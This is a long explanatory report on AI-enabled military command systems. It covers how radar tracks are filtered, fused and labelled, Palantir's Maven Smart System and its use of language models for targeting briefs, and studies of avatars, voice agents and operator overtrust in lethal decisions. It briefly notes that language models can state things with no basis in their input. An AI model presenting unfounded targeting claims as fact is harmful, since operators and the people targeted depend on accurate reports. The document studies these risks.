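# Avatars, Filtered Displays and Operator Trust in AI-Enabled Command Systems

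## What does an AI-enabled command system show its operator?

Command and control, or C2, is the direction of military forces by a commander, together with the people, procedures and systems that support it. *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control* (Madison, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the US Army's research laboratory, defines command as the authority to decide and to order action, and control as the monitoring and steering that goes with it, through direction, feedback and communications. Headquarters long did this work with paper maps, radios and telephones. Computers came into use in the late 1950s, when the US Air Force's SAGE air-defence network began to display radar returns as moving marks on a console.

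An AI-enabled command system adds machine learning to that older machinery. Computer vision picks vehicles out of drone footage, and classifiers attach a probable identity to a radar contact. Other software ranks targets or proposes a weapon for each, and language models write summaries and answer typed questions. The operator is anyone who reads the interface and uses it to act or advise, from a console operator to a commander. Operators work mostly from the common operational picture, the shared display of detected objects, terrain and forces. Before an item appears there, software has combined it with other data, scored it and passed it through a filter.

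The item may then appear as a symbol on a flat map, an object in a perspective display (a flat-screen image of three-dimensional space seen from an oblique viewpoint), or a line in a list of recommendations. An avatar, an animated face or figure through which a software agent speaks, may instead read it aloud. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have long asked whether these forms help operators or merely please them. Many of the experiments date from the 1980s to the 2010s, so applying their results to the software of 2026 takes some care.

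### One aircraft, from echo to sentence

The following example involves a single aircraft flying towards a defended coast. Real systems differ in the order and detail of the steps, and the numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.

A radar sends out pulses and receives energy back from aircraft, but also from waves, rain and birds. A signal processor compares each return with a threshold and keeps only those that exceed it. A lower threshold keeps more returns from small or distant aircraft, but also lets through more false alarms. On older radar scopes, a practised operator could sometimes make out a weak echo in the clutter, but on a modern console the processor has usually removed that echo before it reaches the screen.

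One detection is only a point. Some seconds later the radar sweeps round again, and tracking software tests whether the new point belongs to the same object. If it does, the software extends a track: the running record of one detected object, with its position, motion and supposed identity. The usual method, which goes back to Rudolf Kálmán's work of 1960, is to predict where the aircraft should be and then correct the prediction:

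new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

In the simplest case, K lies between 0 and 1, and it is larger the more precise the radar is compared with the prediction. The filter smooths the displayed course, but a sudden turn shows up late because the software at first treats it largely as noise. If the radar loses the aircraft for a few sweeps, the software can continue the track from prediction alone, so the symbol keeps moving across the screen without new measurements. Unless the display marks such tracks, an operator cannot tell a measured position from an extrapolated one.

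The system then merges reports from several sensors, a step called fusion. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, describes a real missile-defence case in which a long-range radar tracks a ballistic missile and sends the data to a separate command network. In the aircraft example, radar A might have a typical error of 100 metres and radar B one of 300 metres. The standard rule weights each report by the inverse of its squared error, which gives A a weight of 0.9 and B a weight of 0.1. The combined error is about 95 metres, lower than that of either radar alone.

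That figure assumes that both radars measured the same aircraft. Suppose instead that two aircraft are flying 800 metres apart and each radar has picked up only one of them. With these errors, 800 metres is about two and a half times the normal spread between two reports on one object, and a common matching rule accepts gaps of up to three times that spread. The software would then draw one aircraft, 80 metres from where radar A put it. The stated error would still be 95 metres, because the formula for the combined error doesn't include the distance between the two reports. The operator would see a single, precise-looking symbol and no sign that the reports had disagreed.

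Classification assigns an aircraft a type and an allegiance. The evidence includes its speed, height and route, any matching flight plan, and whether it answers an electronic "friend or foe" query. Suppose that 5 in 100 aircraft on this route are hostile, that 90% of hostile aircraft fail to answer the query, and that 10% of the others also fail because their transponder is broken or wrongly set. If an aircraft does not answer, the probability that it is hostile is, by Bayes' rule, 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or about 32%. If 20 in 100 were hostile instead, and nothing else changed, the probability would be 69%. The screen is very unlikely to show the assumed share of hostile aircraft, whether an engineer entered it or the classifier absorbed it from old training data.

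A busy sector may hold hundreds of tracks, so most systems offer a filtered display, in which software has removed, dimmed, grouped or ranked items before the operator sees them. A typical rule hides any aircraft that flies along a civil airway and answers queries. An operator can check a symbol that looks wrong but has no reason to check a track that isn't shown. Ranking software gives each remaining track a threat score based on its speed, heading, distance to the port and the label from the previous step, so a mistaken label also changes the aircraft's rank. The list doesn't show the gaps between scores, so first and second place look the same whether the scores were 0.95 and 0.20 or 0.71 and 0.70.

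The aircraft finally appears on the map as a symbol. The US and NATO standards frame a friendly track in blue, a hostile one in red, a neutral one in green and an unknown one in yellow. They also allow "suspect" and "assumed friend", which show some of the uncertainty, but a track classified as hostile with 69% confidence has the same red frame as one at 99%.

A perspective display may need more information than the data contain. To draw a recognisable aircraft, the software must choose a model of a specific type, even if the evidence supports only "fast jet". It must also place the model at a height, which many surveillance radars measure poorly and some do not measure at all. The oblique view also compresses depth, so two aircraft far apart along the line of sight can appear at almost the same point on the screen.

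In the last step, a language model might write a sentence such as "One hostile fast jet approaching from the north-east, eleven minutes from the port." The sentence omits the probability, the position error and whether the last few positions were measured at all. Language models also sometimes produce statements that have no basis in their input, in prose as fluent as the rest. To check the sentence, an operator would have to work back through the ranking, the filter, the label and the fusion to radar data that the console may not hold. All of this still applies if an avatar speaks the sentence, which adds a face and a voice.

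### The Maven Smart System

A fair amount is public about the Maven Smart System, a fielded system that the American company Palantir builds for the US military. Most of this information comes from officials, Palantir's demonstrations and reporters' sources, so it is better evidence of what the software does than of how well operators perform with it.

It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as a programme to label objects in drone footage. A week into the first combat trials, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. The team paired it with Minotaur, a Navy and Marine Corps tool that computes an object's coordinates and displays them on a map. Minotaur would have given a mislabelled object coordinates just as exact as those of a correctly labelled one.

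Probasco (2024) gives the fullest first-hand account of the later platform in *Building the Tech Coalition*. She interviewed its developers and users and watched an exercise of the 18th Airborne Corps, the Army formation that shaped it. She calls it an AI-based decision-support system. It draws on sensor data from diverse sources, including commercial and military satellites, runs computer vision over the images, and highlights those an intelligence analyst should review. It then passes strike requests from analysts to the people who choose targets, on to the firing unit, and back to analysts who assess the damage. A map shows friendly forces and targets. The software also restricts data and adapts the interface to each user's role and clearance. This is sensible for security, but two people discussing the "common" picture may be seeing different things.

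Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes the screen, drawing on Palantir's public demonstrations. The software takes in data from more than 150 sources. Yellow boxes mark potential targets, blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, and the AI Asset Tasking Recommender proposes which weapons platform and munition to assign to each target. Yellow means "unknown" in the standard symbol sets, so an operator who moves between the two conventions has to remember which one applies, although the screens in service may well differ from the demonstrations.

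Maven is in wide use. *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (Newsmax, 2026), a Reuters report, describes a letter of 9 March 2026 in which the deputy defence secretary ordered that Maven become a program of record, with stable long-term funding, by the end of September. Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) quotes officials who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. They also credited the system with helping US forces to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran. That is about 340 targets a day, but this figure does not measure how accurate the system's picture was.

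*Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, also said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. ExecutiveGov describes the result as a single interface in which users identify targets, weigh responses and follow outcomes. This surely saves time, but it also removes some chances for an operator to notice that two systems disagree.

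Language models were added to the computer vision. Katrina Manson, a reporter who has written a history of the project, told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that US forces were using both in the Iran campaign, and that the language model was Anthropic's Claude. According to the BBC's sources in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, analysts organised satellite images and drone footage in Maven, then fed the data into Claude and other models for tasks such as identifying potential targets. Officials often used the technology to compile one-page briefs that went up the chain of command. A commander who reads such a brief sees the end result of the process described above for the aircraft.

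The model that does this work has changed, but accounts conflict about when. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said in September that all the Maven work had moved off Claude "months ago". The BBC's sources said Claude was still in use in late September, including within Maven. A department spokesperson has since confirmed in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* that all use has ceased, after a dispute over Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the replacement had no operational impact, according to *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026). Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reports that he named models from xAI,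 OpenAI, Google and Nvidia as the successors. The change matters more to operators than its date, because someone who had learned over months where one model tended to go wrong must start again with another, possibly behind the same screen. Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT better and found xAI's Grok much faster, but these remarks don't address accuracy.

NATO has its own version of the Maven Smart System, which its communications agency, NCIA, bought on 25 March 2025. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) already lists language models among its functions. *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025), from NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, describes a training event in Norway that more than 100 people had joined by that August. The centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability*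 (2026) reports that the system reached that status on 22 June 2026 and is accredited for NATO's classified network, and it names Mistral and Meta as suppliers of models. Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*, from November 2026, reports only "initial" capability, but NATO's own statement is the better authority. Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* reports a map interface and more than 50 added applications.

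Enthusiasm among the staff varies. Colonel Arnel David, who directs the NATO programme, complained to Forces News about mid-ranking peers who would rather stick with PowerPoint. An undated Janes report quotes a NATO vice admiral as saying "we are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us".

The NATO version also offers a rare public example of a specific filter. A member nation may provide an image on condition that nobody uses it for targeting. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke explained in SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* that he can tag the image's metadata so that it never appears in the targeting workflow: "you can't even make the mistake anymore." A person sets this rule for a clear reason, and it prevents one kind of error. But an image barred from targeting could still contain a reason not to strike,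 and the operator at the targeting screen will not know the image exists.

Other parts of the subject are still being researched. The Army's Battlespace Visualization and Interaction platform can show the common operational picture in two or three dimensions, from any viewpoint and on many devices. *The Future of Collaborative Human-Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making for Mission Planning* (2022), a paper by Army researchers that describes the platform, argues that the picture should be "as accurate and realistic as technologically possible" while staying understandable. Critics of such design goals use the term naive realism for the mistaken belief that a more lifelike display is more useful. Madison and colleagues propose human "deception checkers" who would validate incoming sensor data before it reaches the picture. None of these accounts of Maven mentions an avatar.

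### What happens on the operator's side

Researchers have a fairly settled vocabulary for how a display affects its operator, and situational awareness is the broadest term in it. Mica Endsley divided it into three levels in a 1995 paper in *Human Factors*. At the first level, the operator perceives what is present, such as a fast track north-east of the port. At the second, the operator understands what it means, for instance that the aircraft has left the airway and is not answering, so it may be an attacker or an airliner with a fault. At the third, the operator anticipates what comes next, such as where the aircraft will be in ten minutes and whether an interceptor could reach it first.

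Software can do the operator's work at each level. The filter determines what the operator can perceive, the label supplies its meaning, and the countdown to the port supplies the projection. An operator can therefore repeat a correct projection without understanding anything about the aircraft, and nobody will notice until the software makes an incorrect one.

Workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up. Hiding 200 civil tracks reduces the work of searching, but a recommendation adds the work of checking it, if anyone does. The director of the agency that then ran Maven said in March 2026 that the system can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, according to Tom's Hardware. Sankar claims that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours, according to Clubic.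 If that person looked at every strike, each would get about 14 seconds. These figures come from an official and a vendor and can't be treated as measurements, but they indicate how fast an operator would have to review.

In 2004, John Lee and Katrina See defined trust as an attitude, the belief that the system will help the operator towards a goal in a situation of uncertainty and risk. Reliance is behaviour, meaning whether the operator acts on the system's output. An operator can easily have one without the other. Someone who distrusts the "hostile" label may still act on it because there is no time to do anything else, and someone who trusts it may still classify the track by hand when there is time. Lee and See traced trust to information about how the system has performed, how it works, and what its designers built it for.

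They wanted trust to be calibrated, meaning that it rises and falls with how reliable the system is in each case. This requires operators to decide how much to trust each part of the system separately. The same system may track an aircraft very well and classify it badly in heavy rain, so a single level of trust would be wrong for one or the other. Probasco describes an encouraging case from the 18th Airborne Corps, where soldiers noticed that an algorithm was doing worse as the weather changed and told the developers, who improved it. Those soldiers had the developers nearby and a new round of development every 90 days, which most of the 100,000 users in 2026 presumably do not have.

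Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. It leads to errors of commission, as when an operator accepts the red frame and recommends firing on an airliner, and to errors of omission, as when a hostile aircraft goes unnoticed because the filter hid it and nobody looked. It is disputed whether something similar happened in a real strike. Bloomberg reported that Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven's AI before a US strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 123 children. Sankar calls that account inaccurate. He thinks human error is likely and, Clubic reports, defers to a forthcoming official report. Until that report appears, the case can't be counted as evidence for or against automation bias.

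To say where in the chain a machine has taken over, researchers commonly use the model that Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000. They distinguished four stages at which automation can act, each to a low or a high degree:

- **Information acquisition:** software steers the radar towards the aircraft, highlights its return or filters out others.
- **Information analysis:** software fuses the reports, predicts the course and labels the aircraft hostile.
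- **Decision selection:** software recommends which interceptor to send, or offers a short list.
- **Action implementation:** software transmits the order or launches the weapon, with or without a person's consent.

According to public descriptions, Maven does a great deal at the first two stages, makes recommendations at the third, and moves requests and approvals between people at the fourth. Palantir's standard assurance, which Reuters repeats, is that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans select and approve targets. This assurance is about the last two stages, and it can be true even when the human who approves a target has only the evidence that the first two stages let through.

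Avatars, three-dimensional scenes and filters are separate design choices that enter this chain at different points. A filter changes what evidence reaches the operator. A three-dimensional scene may contain exactly the same tracks as a flat map, but it changes how well people can judge distance, height and shape. An avatar adds the impression that somebody is speaking, whether it reads out a complete list or a heavily cut one. If an experiment compares an old console with a new one that has all three, researchers cannot tell which feature caused the result. If errors fall by a tenth, for example, the filter may have cut them by a fifth while the avatar added back half of that reduction. To separate the effects, researchers have to change one feature and hold the tracks, the task and the accuracy of the software constant. To learn how the features interact as well, they need to test all eight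 combinations, which takes many operators.

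## Does an avatar or a voice help the operator understand the situation?

Much of the published work on avatars for headquarters comes from DSTO, the Australian defence science organisation that later became the DST Group. Around 2001 it opened the Future Operations Centre Analysis Laboratory (FOCAL), a room with a very large, semi-immersive display where researchers could try out new kinds of command centre. They called their avatars Virtual Advisers. In *ENGAGE* (2011), Nowina-Krowicki, Zschorn and colleagues argued that because people usually explain complicated situations face to face, a talking head might explain what a display can only show. They added that it could repeat a briefing in several places at once without taking up staff.

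### Franco, ENGAGE and the Virtual Advisers

The first adviser was Franco, a three-dimensional talking head that could deliver a prepared briefing or answer spoken questions about military equipment. It could also show pictures, video clips, tables and map locations. In the 2003 paper *Spoken Dialogue for Virtual Advisers in a semi-immersive Command and Control environment*, Estival, Broughton and colleagues judged Franco a successful demonstration but listed three faults: the voice sounded unnatural, the dialogue followed rigid keyword rules, and the speech recogniser worked only for the few people who had trained it.

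They replaced Franco with several advisers, each with its own face, voice, accent and field, such as legal issues. The advisers took turns to brief a planning team on the parts of a commander's initial guidance, and answered questions after each part. Behind the faces, a chain of software agents chose and phrased the answers. Suppose an operator asks for the range of a MiG-29 fighter:

1. The Speaker agent turns the recognised words into a logical query.
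2. The Conductor agent passes the query to every Information Source agent, and each searches its own facts or an outside database.
3. The Conductor compares the replies. It prefers one that the sending agent holds as certain, that leaves no blanks and that matches the form of the question.
4. The Multimedia Presenter receives the chosen reply, for instance 810 nautical miles and a photograph, and selects the media for it.
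5. The Natural Language Generator fits the reply into a sentence template, and the adviser speaks the sentence.

Certainty affects which reply is chosen, but in the published example the Conductor does not pass it on. The wording could even mislead listeners, because the generator rotates through its templates. An answer might begin "The Mig-29 is" the first time and "I understand that the Mig-29 is" the second. Many listeners would hear some doubt in the second version, though both come from the same entry. The templates did have an advantage over today's language models, because they could only repeat what a source held and so could not make up a range.

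Wark, Zschorn and colleagues (2002) had already claimed in *ATTITUDE*, a DSTO poster, that such dialogue "builds trust through interaction". A year later, only members of the research group had tried the new system. Estival and colleagues left open whether this way of presenting information helps in a command centre, and planned experiments for 2003 and 2004.

By 2011 DSTO had also written ENGAGE, software that adds gestures to an avatar's speech automatically. An expert who writes a briefing rarely knows how to animate a face, so ENGAGE works from the text alone. It parses each sentence, treats the words up to and including the main verb as the topic, and adds nods and eyebrow movements to the nouns and verbs in the rest.

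A module called the Confidence Engine then uses a confidence value attached to the utterance to make the avatar look and sound more or less sure. It can insert pauses and fillers at the start of the utterance, or before prepositions, verbs, nouns and newly introduced technical terms, and change how fast the avatar speaks. During a silent pause the avatar may tilt its head, puff its cheeks or blink differently, and during a filler it may frown. When the confidence value changes, the head drops, and the software can strengthen or weaken an anxious expression made by blending anger and fear.

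This addresses a problem from the previous section, where the spoken sentence about the aircraft reached the operator without its probability. But the value applies to the whole utterance, so the avatar may hesitate before "jet" or "approaching" even if only "hostile" is in doubt. Designers also set each adviser's personality profile with sliders, so two advisers could express the same value differently. Nowina-Krowicki and colleagues give no rule for converting a frown back into a number, whereas an operator can read "69%" directly from a label. They describe the behaviour models as only a proof of concept. They say ENGAGE has improved users' engagement in most cases so far, but they give no measurements, and an engaged listener may still misunderstand.

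Defence R&D Canada took up the idea at about the same time, and in April 2011 began a three-year project on a virtual assistant for intelligence analysts. Gouin, Lavigne and Bergeron-Guyard set out the requirements in their 2012 paper, *Human-Computer Interaction with an Intelligence Virtual Analyst*. The assistant should hold a dialogue with analysts and adapt its displays to each user's role, task and preferences. They considered a voice alone, an icon and a two- or three-dimensional character, perhaps with one character for the weather and another for recommended courses of action. The face and tone could reflect how urgent or certain a message was. They drew on DSTO's work for this, and also passed on a warning that a nearly human face may put people off. They ran no experiment of their own and wrote that more experiments on avatars were needed.

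### Two trials of the avatar

DST later built a system that assembles whole multimedia stories narrated by an avatar. In *Now This Changes Everything*, Nowina-Krowicki, Argent and colleagues (2018) thought the narrative should ideally be cut back to ordinary visualisations as the audience gets to know the situation, which would make the avatar mainly for newcomers.

Some eighteen years after Franco, the University of Newcastle in New South Wales tested the storyteller on newcomers. Blackmore, Smith and colleagues, in *Evaluating a virtual human storyteller for improved decision support*, recruited students, mostly of computing and psychology, in May and June 2019, and 87 of them completed the trial. Each watched one of three versions of a video, just under three minutes long, about an invented conflict. It covered who was involved, what they had done to each other and where. All the versions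 used the same news-style pictures:

- **Text:** the story appeared as writing over the pictures, without sound.
- **Audio:** a synthetic voice read the story, and the screen showed only a short headline.
- **Avatar:** an animated head and shoulders, placed like a newsreader, spoke with the same synthetic voice.

The students then took a recall test worth 25 marks and rated their workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire. Average recall did not differ significantly between the groups (F(2,84) = 0.138, p = 0.871). These figures imply that the version a student saw accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in scores. Workload did not differ significantly either, overall (F(2,84) = 0.340, p = 0.713) or on any of the questionnaire's six scales. The groups had been well matched on a memory test taken beforehand.

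Blackmore and colleagues still called the result promising, because the avatar group had the highest scores and the widest range. They suggest that some people may find it easier to remember what an avatar tells them. This argument is weak because the highest scores in a group of about 29 depend on a few people, and if the average is no higher, a wider spread has to include some lower scores too.

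A more serious problem, which the paper acknowledges, is that the recall test was far too hard. The average score was 5.03 out of 25 and the best student got 14, so most scores were bunched near the bottom, which would have made a real advantage hard to detect. The groups were also rather small, with 29 people in each. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more, which is large for a change in presentation. So the trial doesn't support the avatar, but it doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

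Earlier research on teaching gives some reason to expect that an avatar would do little to improve an operator's understanding. Blackmore and colleagues cite a 2011 review in which most studies of on-screen teaching characters found no improvement in learning. They also cite work from 2018 in which viewers spent much of their time looking at an instructor's face and less time looking at the task area, but learned no more or less. An operator who watched an avatar in the same way would spend less time looking at the map.

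In a follow-up study, *Evaluating instruction quality across narrative modality using measures of real-time cognitive load*, Smith, Blackmore and colleagues (2021) had participants carry out three logistics tasks based on the video game Minecraft. Participants first crossed a landscape and collected boxes of medical supplies, then marked what they had seen on a paper map, and finally distributed boxes among loading zones in a harbour. Video briefings gave the instructions as text, audio or an avatar, and new instructions arrived partway through the first and third tasks. To measure workload as it changed, the researchers used the Detection Response Task, which times how fast a person presses a button after a buzz on the shoulder.

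The avatar group tended to do best. Its scores in the box tasks were slightly higher and less scattered, and it reacted best overall to the buzzer. Everyone did poorly on the map. The audio group came last overall, even though it heard the same voice as the avatar group. If that result held up, it would be evidence that seeing a face helps.

However, the pandemic cut recruitment to 17 people, with five in the text group and six in each of the others. Smith and colleagues call their results "indicative rather than robust". The text group included one slow participant, who can considerably change the average of a group of five. The researchers also suspect that some people ignored the briefing and picked up every box they saw, but they couldn't check this without eye tracking.

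Both trials used students and fixed scripts. Participants in the 2019 test had to remember a story, which is closest to the first level of situational awareness, perceiving what is present. Nobody had to interpret an ambiguous track or predict where it would be in ten minutes. The two strongest arguments for Virtual Advisers are that operators can question them and that a face can convey doubt. Neither trial tested these arguments, because participants could not question the avatar and the trials did not vary how sure it appeared to be.

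### Agents without a face

The main feature of a British system for underwater vehicles was that operators could ask it questions. These vehicles work alone for long periods, communicate over slow acoustic links, and may change their plans along the way. Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues (2018), in *Keep Me in the Loop*, added a typed chat window called MIRIAM to SeeTrack, a commercial display with a map and a status table. An operator could ask how far a survey had got, and the chat also showed unprompted warnings, such as when a battery was below 50%.

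Sixteen people who had worked on the original system watched a recorded mission at eight times normal speed. The experimenter paused it at set points and asked eight questions about the vehicle and the mission, such as whether the battery would last to the recovery point. On average, participants answered 85% correctly. They used the chat for 6.3 of the eight answers and SeeTrack for 3.9, counting answers that drew on both. Participants who relied more on the chat tended to answer more questions correctly (a correlation of 0.72, after allowing for each person's preference for spatial images), while those who relied more on SeeTrack tended to answer fewer correctly (−0.58).

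Robb and colleagues present this as evidence that chat can improve awareness over graphics alone, but every participant had both, and the most attentive ones may simply have used the chat more. The chat could also answer some of the test questions almost word for word, such as the one about total mission progress. That makes it a useful way to look things up quickly, but an operator who looks up a figure hasn't necessarily understood the mission.

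One participant thought the chat would help operators confirm what they saw on SeeTrack and decide more assertively. But the chat and the display drew on the same mission data. If a sensor had given a wrong battery level, both would have shown it, and the operator would have become more confident for no good reason.

An experiment at Coventry University did include a condition without messages. The journal article *Can we talk?* (Bogg, Birrell and colleagues, 2020) reports the experiment, and Bogg's doctoral thesis, *Improving Human Autonomy Teaming Efficacy Through a Voice Communication Interface* (2021), gives the details. Twenty-four university staff and students cleared moving targets from a simplified radar screen before the targets collided or reached the centre. A software teammate sent no messages, sent written messages or spoke the same messages aloud, and every participant tried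 all three conditions. The messages contained warnings, requests for work and sometimes advice, and described only what was already visible on the display. Participants were divided into four groups of six, each with a different degree of automation, from manual control to supervision.

Participants cleared 13.74 targets a minute with the voice and 13.25 with no messages, a gain of about 4%. The rate with text messages fell in between. The thesis concludes that the messages had to be spoken to make a significant difference, but the significant comparison was between voice and no messages, which doesn't establish that voice beats text. The analysis also treated each minute of play as a separate sample, so 24 people supplied 240 observations per condition. Minutes from the same person tend to be similar, so the reported p-value of 0.022 makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

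Neither situational awareness nor workload improved significantly overall. The awareness test was also close to useless, because participants left 70% of the questions unanswered when the screen froze, and the average score was about 8%. Bogg suspects that participants were following the targets' relative positions and movements but couldn't put this into words, and he takes their better performance as indirect evidence of better awareness. That may be right, but people can also clear more targets because a voice keeps prompting them.

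Twenty-one of the 24 participants preferred the voice, and 18 made comments that Bogg counted as signs of better awareness. One said the voice saved them from checking other parts of the screen. Written messages were easy to overlook. One participant remembered two of them, although the log recorded 76. This is the study's best practical argument for speech, but many real operators are already listening to radio traffic.

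The group that received advice on which targets to clear was in the situation closest to that of operators using a command system that makes recommendations. Its members cleared slightly more targets with the voice than without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the software suggested a riskier strategy for a higher score, they followed 53% of the written suggestions and 75% of the spoken ones. They dropped about two-thirds of the recommendations they had accepted within eight seconds, so they weren't following the advice blindly. The group had only six people, so these percentages are rough, but they suggest that a voice can change what operators do without improving their understanding of the situation.

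More recent agents for headquarters and exercises can answer a far wider range of questions than Franco could, but the published claims about them aren't about understanding. War Room (2024), the US Army War College's online journal, describes a "hybrid AI avatar" in a wargame. A student asked it how long a mechanised battalion would take to drive from a port to its objective. It estimated about six hours and suggested how to ease the move, and a Marine officer then proposed a change to the plan. One anecdote can't show whether a staff officer with a planning table would have prompted the same change. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that a US division used software as its higher headquarters in an exercise. The software supplied updates on the enemy and on damage from strikes, to keep the staff busy at a realistic pace.

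Australia now has something similar for training air battle managers, who direct aircraft from a console. *The training force of the future* (Australian Department of Defence, 2026) describes language-model agents that play the other people in a simulated control room. Trainees reportedly couldn't tell them from human role players, though the department gives no figures. This is an advance on an adviser with rotating templates. But an adviser, unlike a role player, has to be correct as well as convincing, and being unable to tell a machine from a colleague doesn't help trainees spot its mistakes.

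China's National University of Defence Technology has tested a "digital chief of staff" against five experienced officers in a simulated amphibious assault. According to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială militară a Chinei i-a depășit pe comandanții umani*, a Romanian report based on the South China Morning Post, the system made decisions 43% faster and recalled vital data with over 90% accuracy under jamming. Those figures measure the system's speed and memory, and are little evidence of what the officers beside it understood. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe the effect of such tools on human thinking and decisions in US Army exercises as "unexplored".

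### Face, voice, dialogue or information?

An avatar that answers questions aloud differs from a silent map in at least four ways, and each needs its own comparison.

| Comparison | What it isolates | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Display alone, or with written messages | Added information and prompts | Bogg: no clear overall gain |
| The same messages, written or spoken | Voice | Blackmore and colleagues: no difference in recall. Bogg: voice preferred, no clear advantage in output |
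| The same speech, with or without a face | Face | Blackmore and colleagues: no difference in recall. Smith and colleagues: face ahead, with 12 people |
| The same facts, volunteered or in reply to questions | Dialogue | No comparison. Robb and colleagues found only a correlation |

The case for an avatar's face is the weakest, because the larger of the two trials that tested it separately found no effect. A voice plausibly helps when the operator is busy looking at something else. Any benefit most likely comes from quick access to information, which a text box can also provide.

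Dialogue is the hardest of the four to isolate, because operators who ask questions also get different information. One solution is to pair participants, so that the first questions the agent freely and the second receives the same answers at the same moments without asking. If the first operator understands the situation better, asking the questions helped, but if both understand it equally well, the benefit came from the information in the answers.

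Such a trial would need more people than most of these studies had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, researchers need about 64 people in each of two groups. About 34 people in total are enough if each operator works under every condition, with a new scenario each time and in varied order, and a person's scores in two conditions correlate at about 0.5. The questions should be easy enough that people get perhaps half of them right, and should cover where a track is, where it is heading and what it means. Some of the agent's messages should be wrong while the map is right, because an operator who understands the situation should notice the error.

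## Do operators trust a human-like agent too much?

Wark and colleagues wrote on their 2002 poster that natural-language dialogue builds trust. They presented this as a benefit but gave no measurements. Trust is a benefit only if it matches the adviser's reliability. An operator who talks to a pleasant adviser for an hour may trust it more without learning when it tends to be wrong.

To find out whether people trust an agent too much, researchers have to look separately at how people respond to its correct and its incorrect advice. People who accept more of both have become more compliant, while those who accept more of the correct advice and less of the incorrect have better calibrated trust. Many experiments report a single figure for trust, which can't distinguish the two. The more detailed experiments suggest that people accept far too much advice when they are unsure themselves, but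 that the agent's face has little effect on this. Its words and tone seem to matter more.

### A smiling doctor

Pak, Fink and colleagues (2012), in *Decision support aids with anthropomorphic characteristics influence trust and performance*, tested a minimal human-like feature, a picture of a person. They asked 45 students and 45 people aged 64 to 83, none of whom had diabetes, 30 questions about managing the disease. A third of the participants worked alone. The others used a simulated smartphone app that suggested an answer beside a picture of either a set of gears or a smiling young woman doctor. Both versions made the same 30 suggestions, 10 of which were wrong. Participants could agree, disagree, or accept a 30-second penalty to look at the other options first. They learned the correct answer after each question.

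The students trusted the version with the doctor's picture more than the one with the gears (5.40 against 4.46 on a seven-point scale), while the older participants trusted both about equally (5.12 and 5.20). But both age groups relied more on the doctor. On a scale from 1 (disagreeing at once) to 4 (agreeing at once), the students averaged 3.29 with the doctor and 2.98 with the gears, and the older group averaged 3.34 and 3.09. Because the older participants relied more on the doctor without reporting more trust, a questionnaire alone would not have shown the effect on them.

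The extra reliance did not measurably reduce accuracy. Participants got 65–66% of the answers right with the doctor and 62–63% with the gears, not a significant difference. However, anyone who had agreed with every suggestion would have scored 67%, so on average the participants' own checking did not improve their scores. Pak and colleagues say the doctor led to faster answers at equal accuracy, but the difference in time wasn't significant either. They also didn't report reliance separately for right and wrong suggestions, so the experiment can't show whether the picture led people to accept more mistakes.

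The age difference may not hold today, since only 11% of Americans over 65 owned a smartphone in 2011. The modest effect is more in line with other research. Pak and colleagues cite a 2007 meta-analysis of 25 studies in which a human-like face accounted for about 2.6% of the variation in people's ratings of an interface and even less of the variation in their performance.

### Random advice about whether to kill

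*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) used a simulated drone war, which is somewhat closer to command work than diabetes questions are. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed with them in half the trials and disagreed in the other half, regardless of which answer was correct. Participants then chose again, and finally either fired a missile or withdrew.

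To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. The robot told participants at the start that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs. Participants did not learn during the task whether an answer was right.

In the first experiment, 135 undergraduates reversed their identification in 58.3% of the cases in which the robot disagreed, and their accuracy in those cases fell from an initial 72.1% to 53.8%. In the second, 423 people recruited online reversed theirs in 67.3% of such cases, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. Participants almost always kept their answer when the robot agreed, so accuracy over a whole session fell by about half as much. They were somewhat less willing to change "ally" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "ally".

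Holbrook and colleagues did not recruit either group from the military. They say that the task does not resemble real threat-detection procedures, and call for studies with soldiers, police and emergency medical staff. A trained operator would know more about the images and the software and might stick to their own judgment more often, but might also have less time to think.

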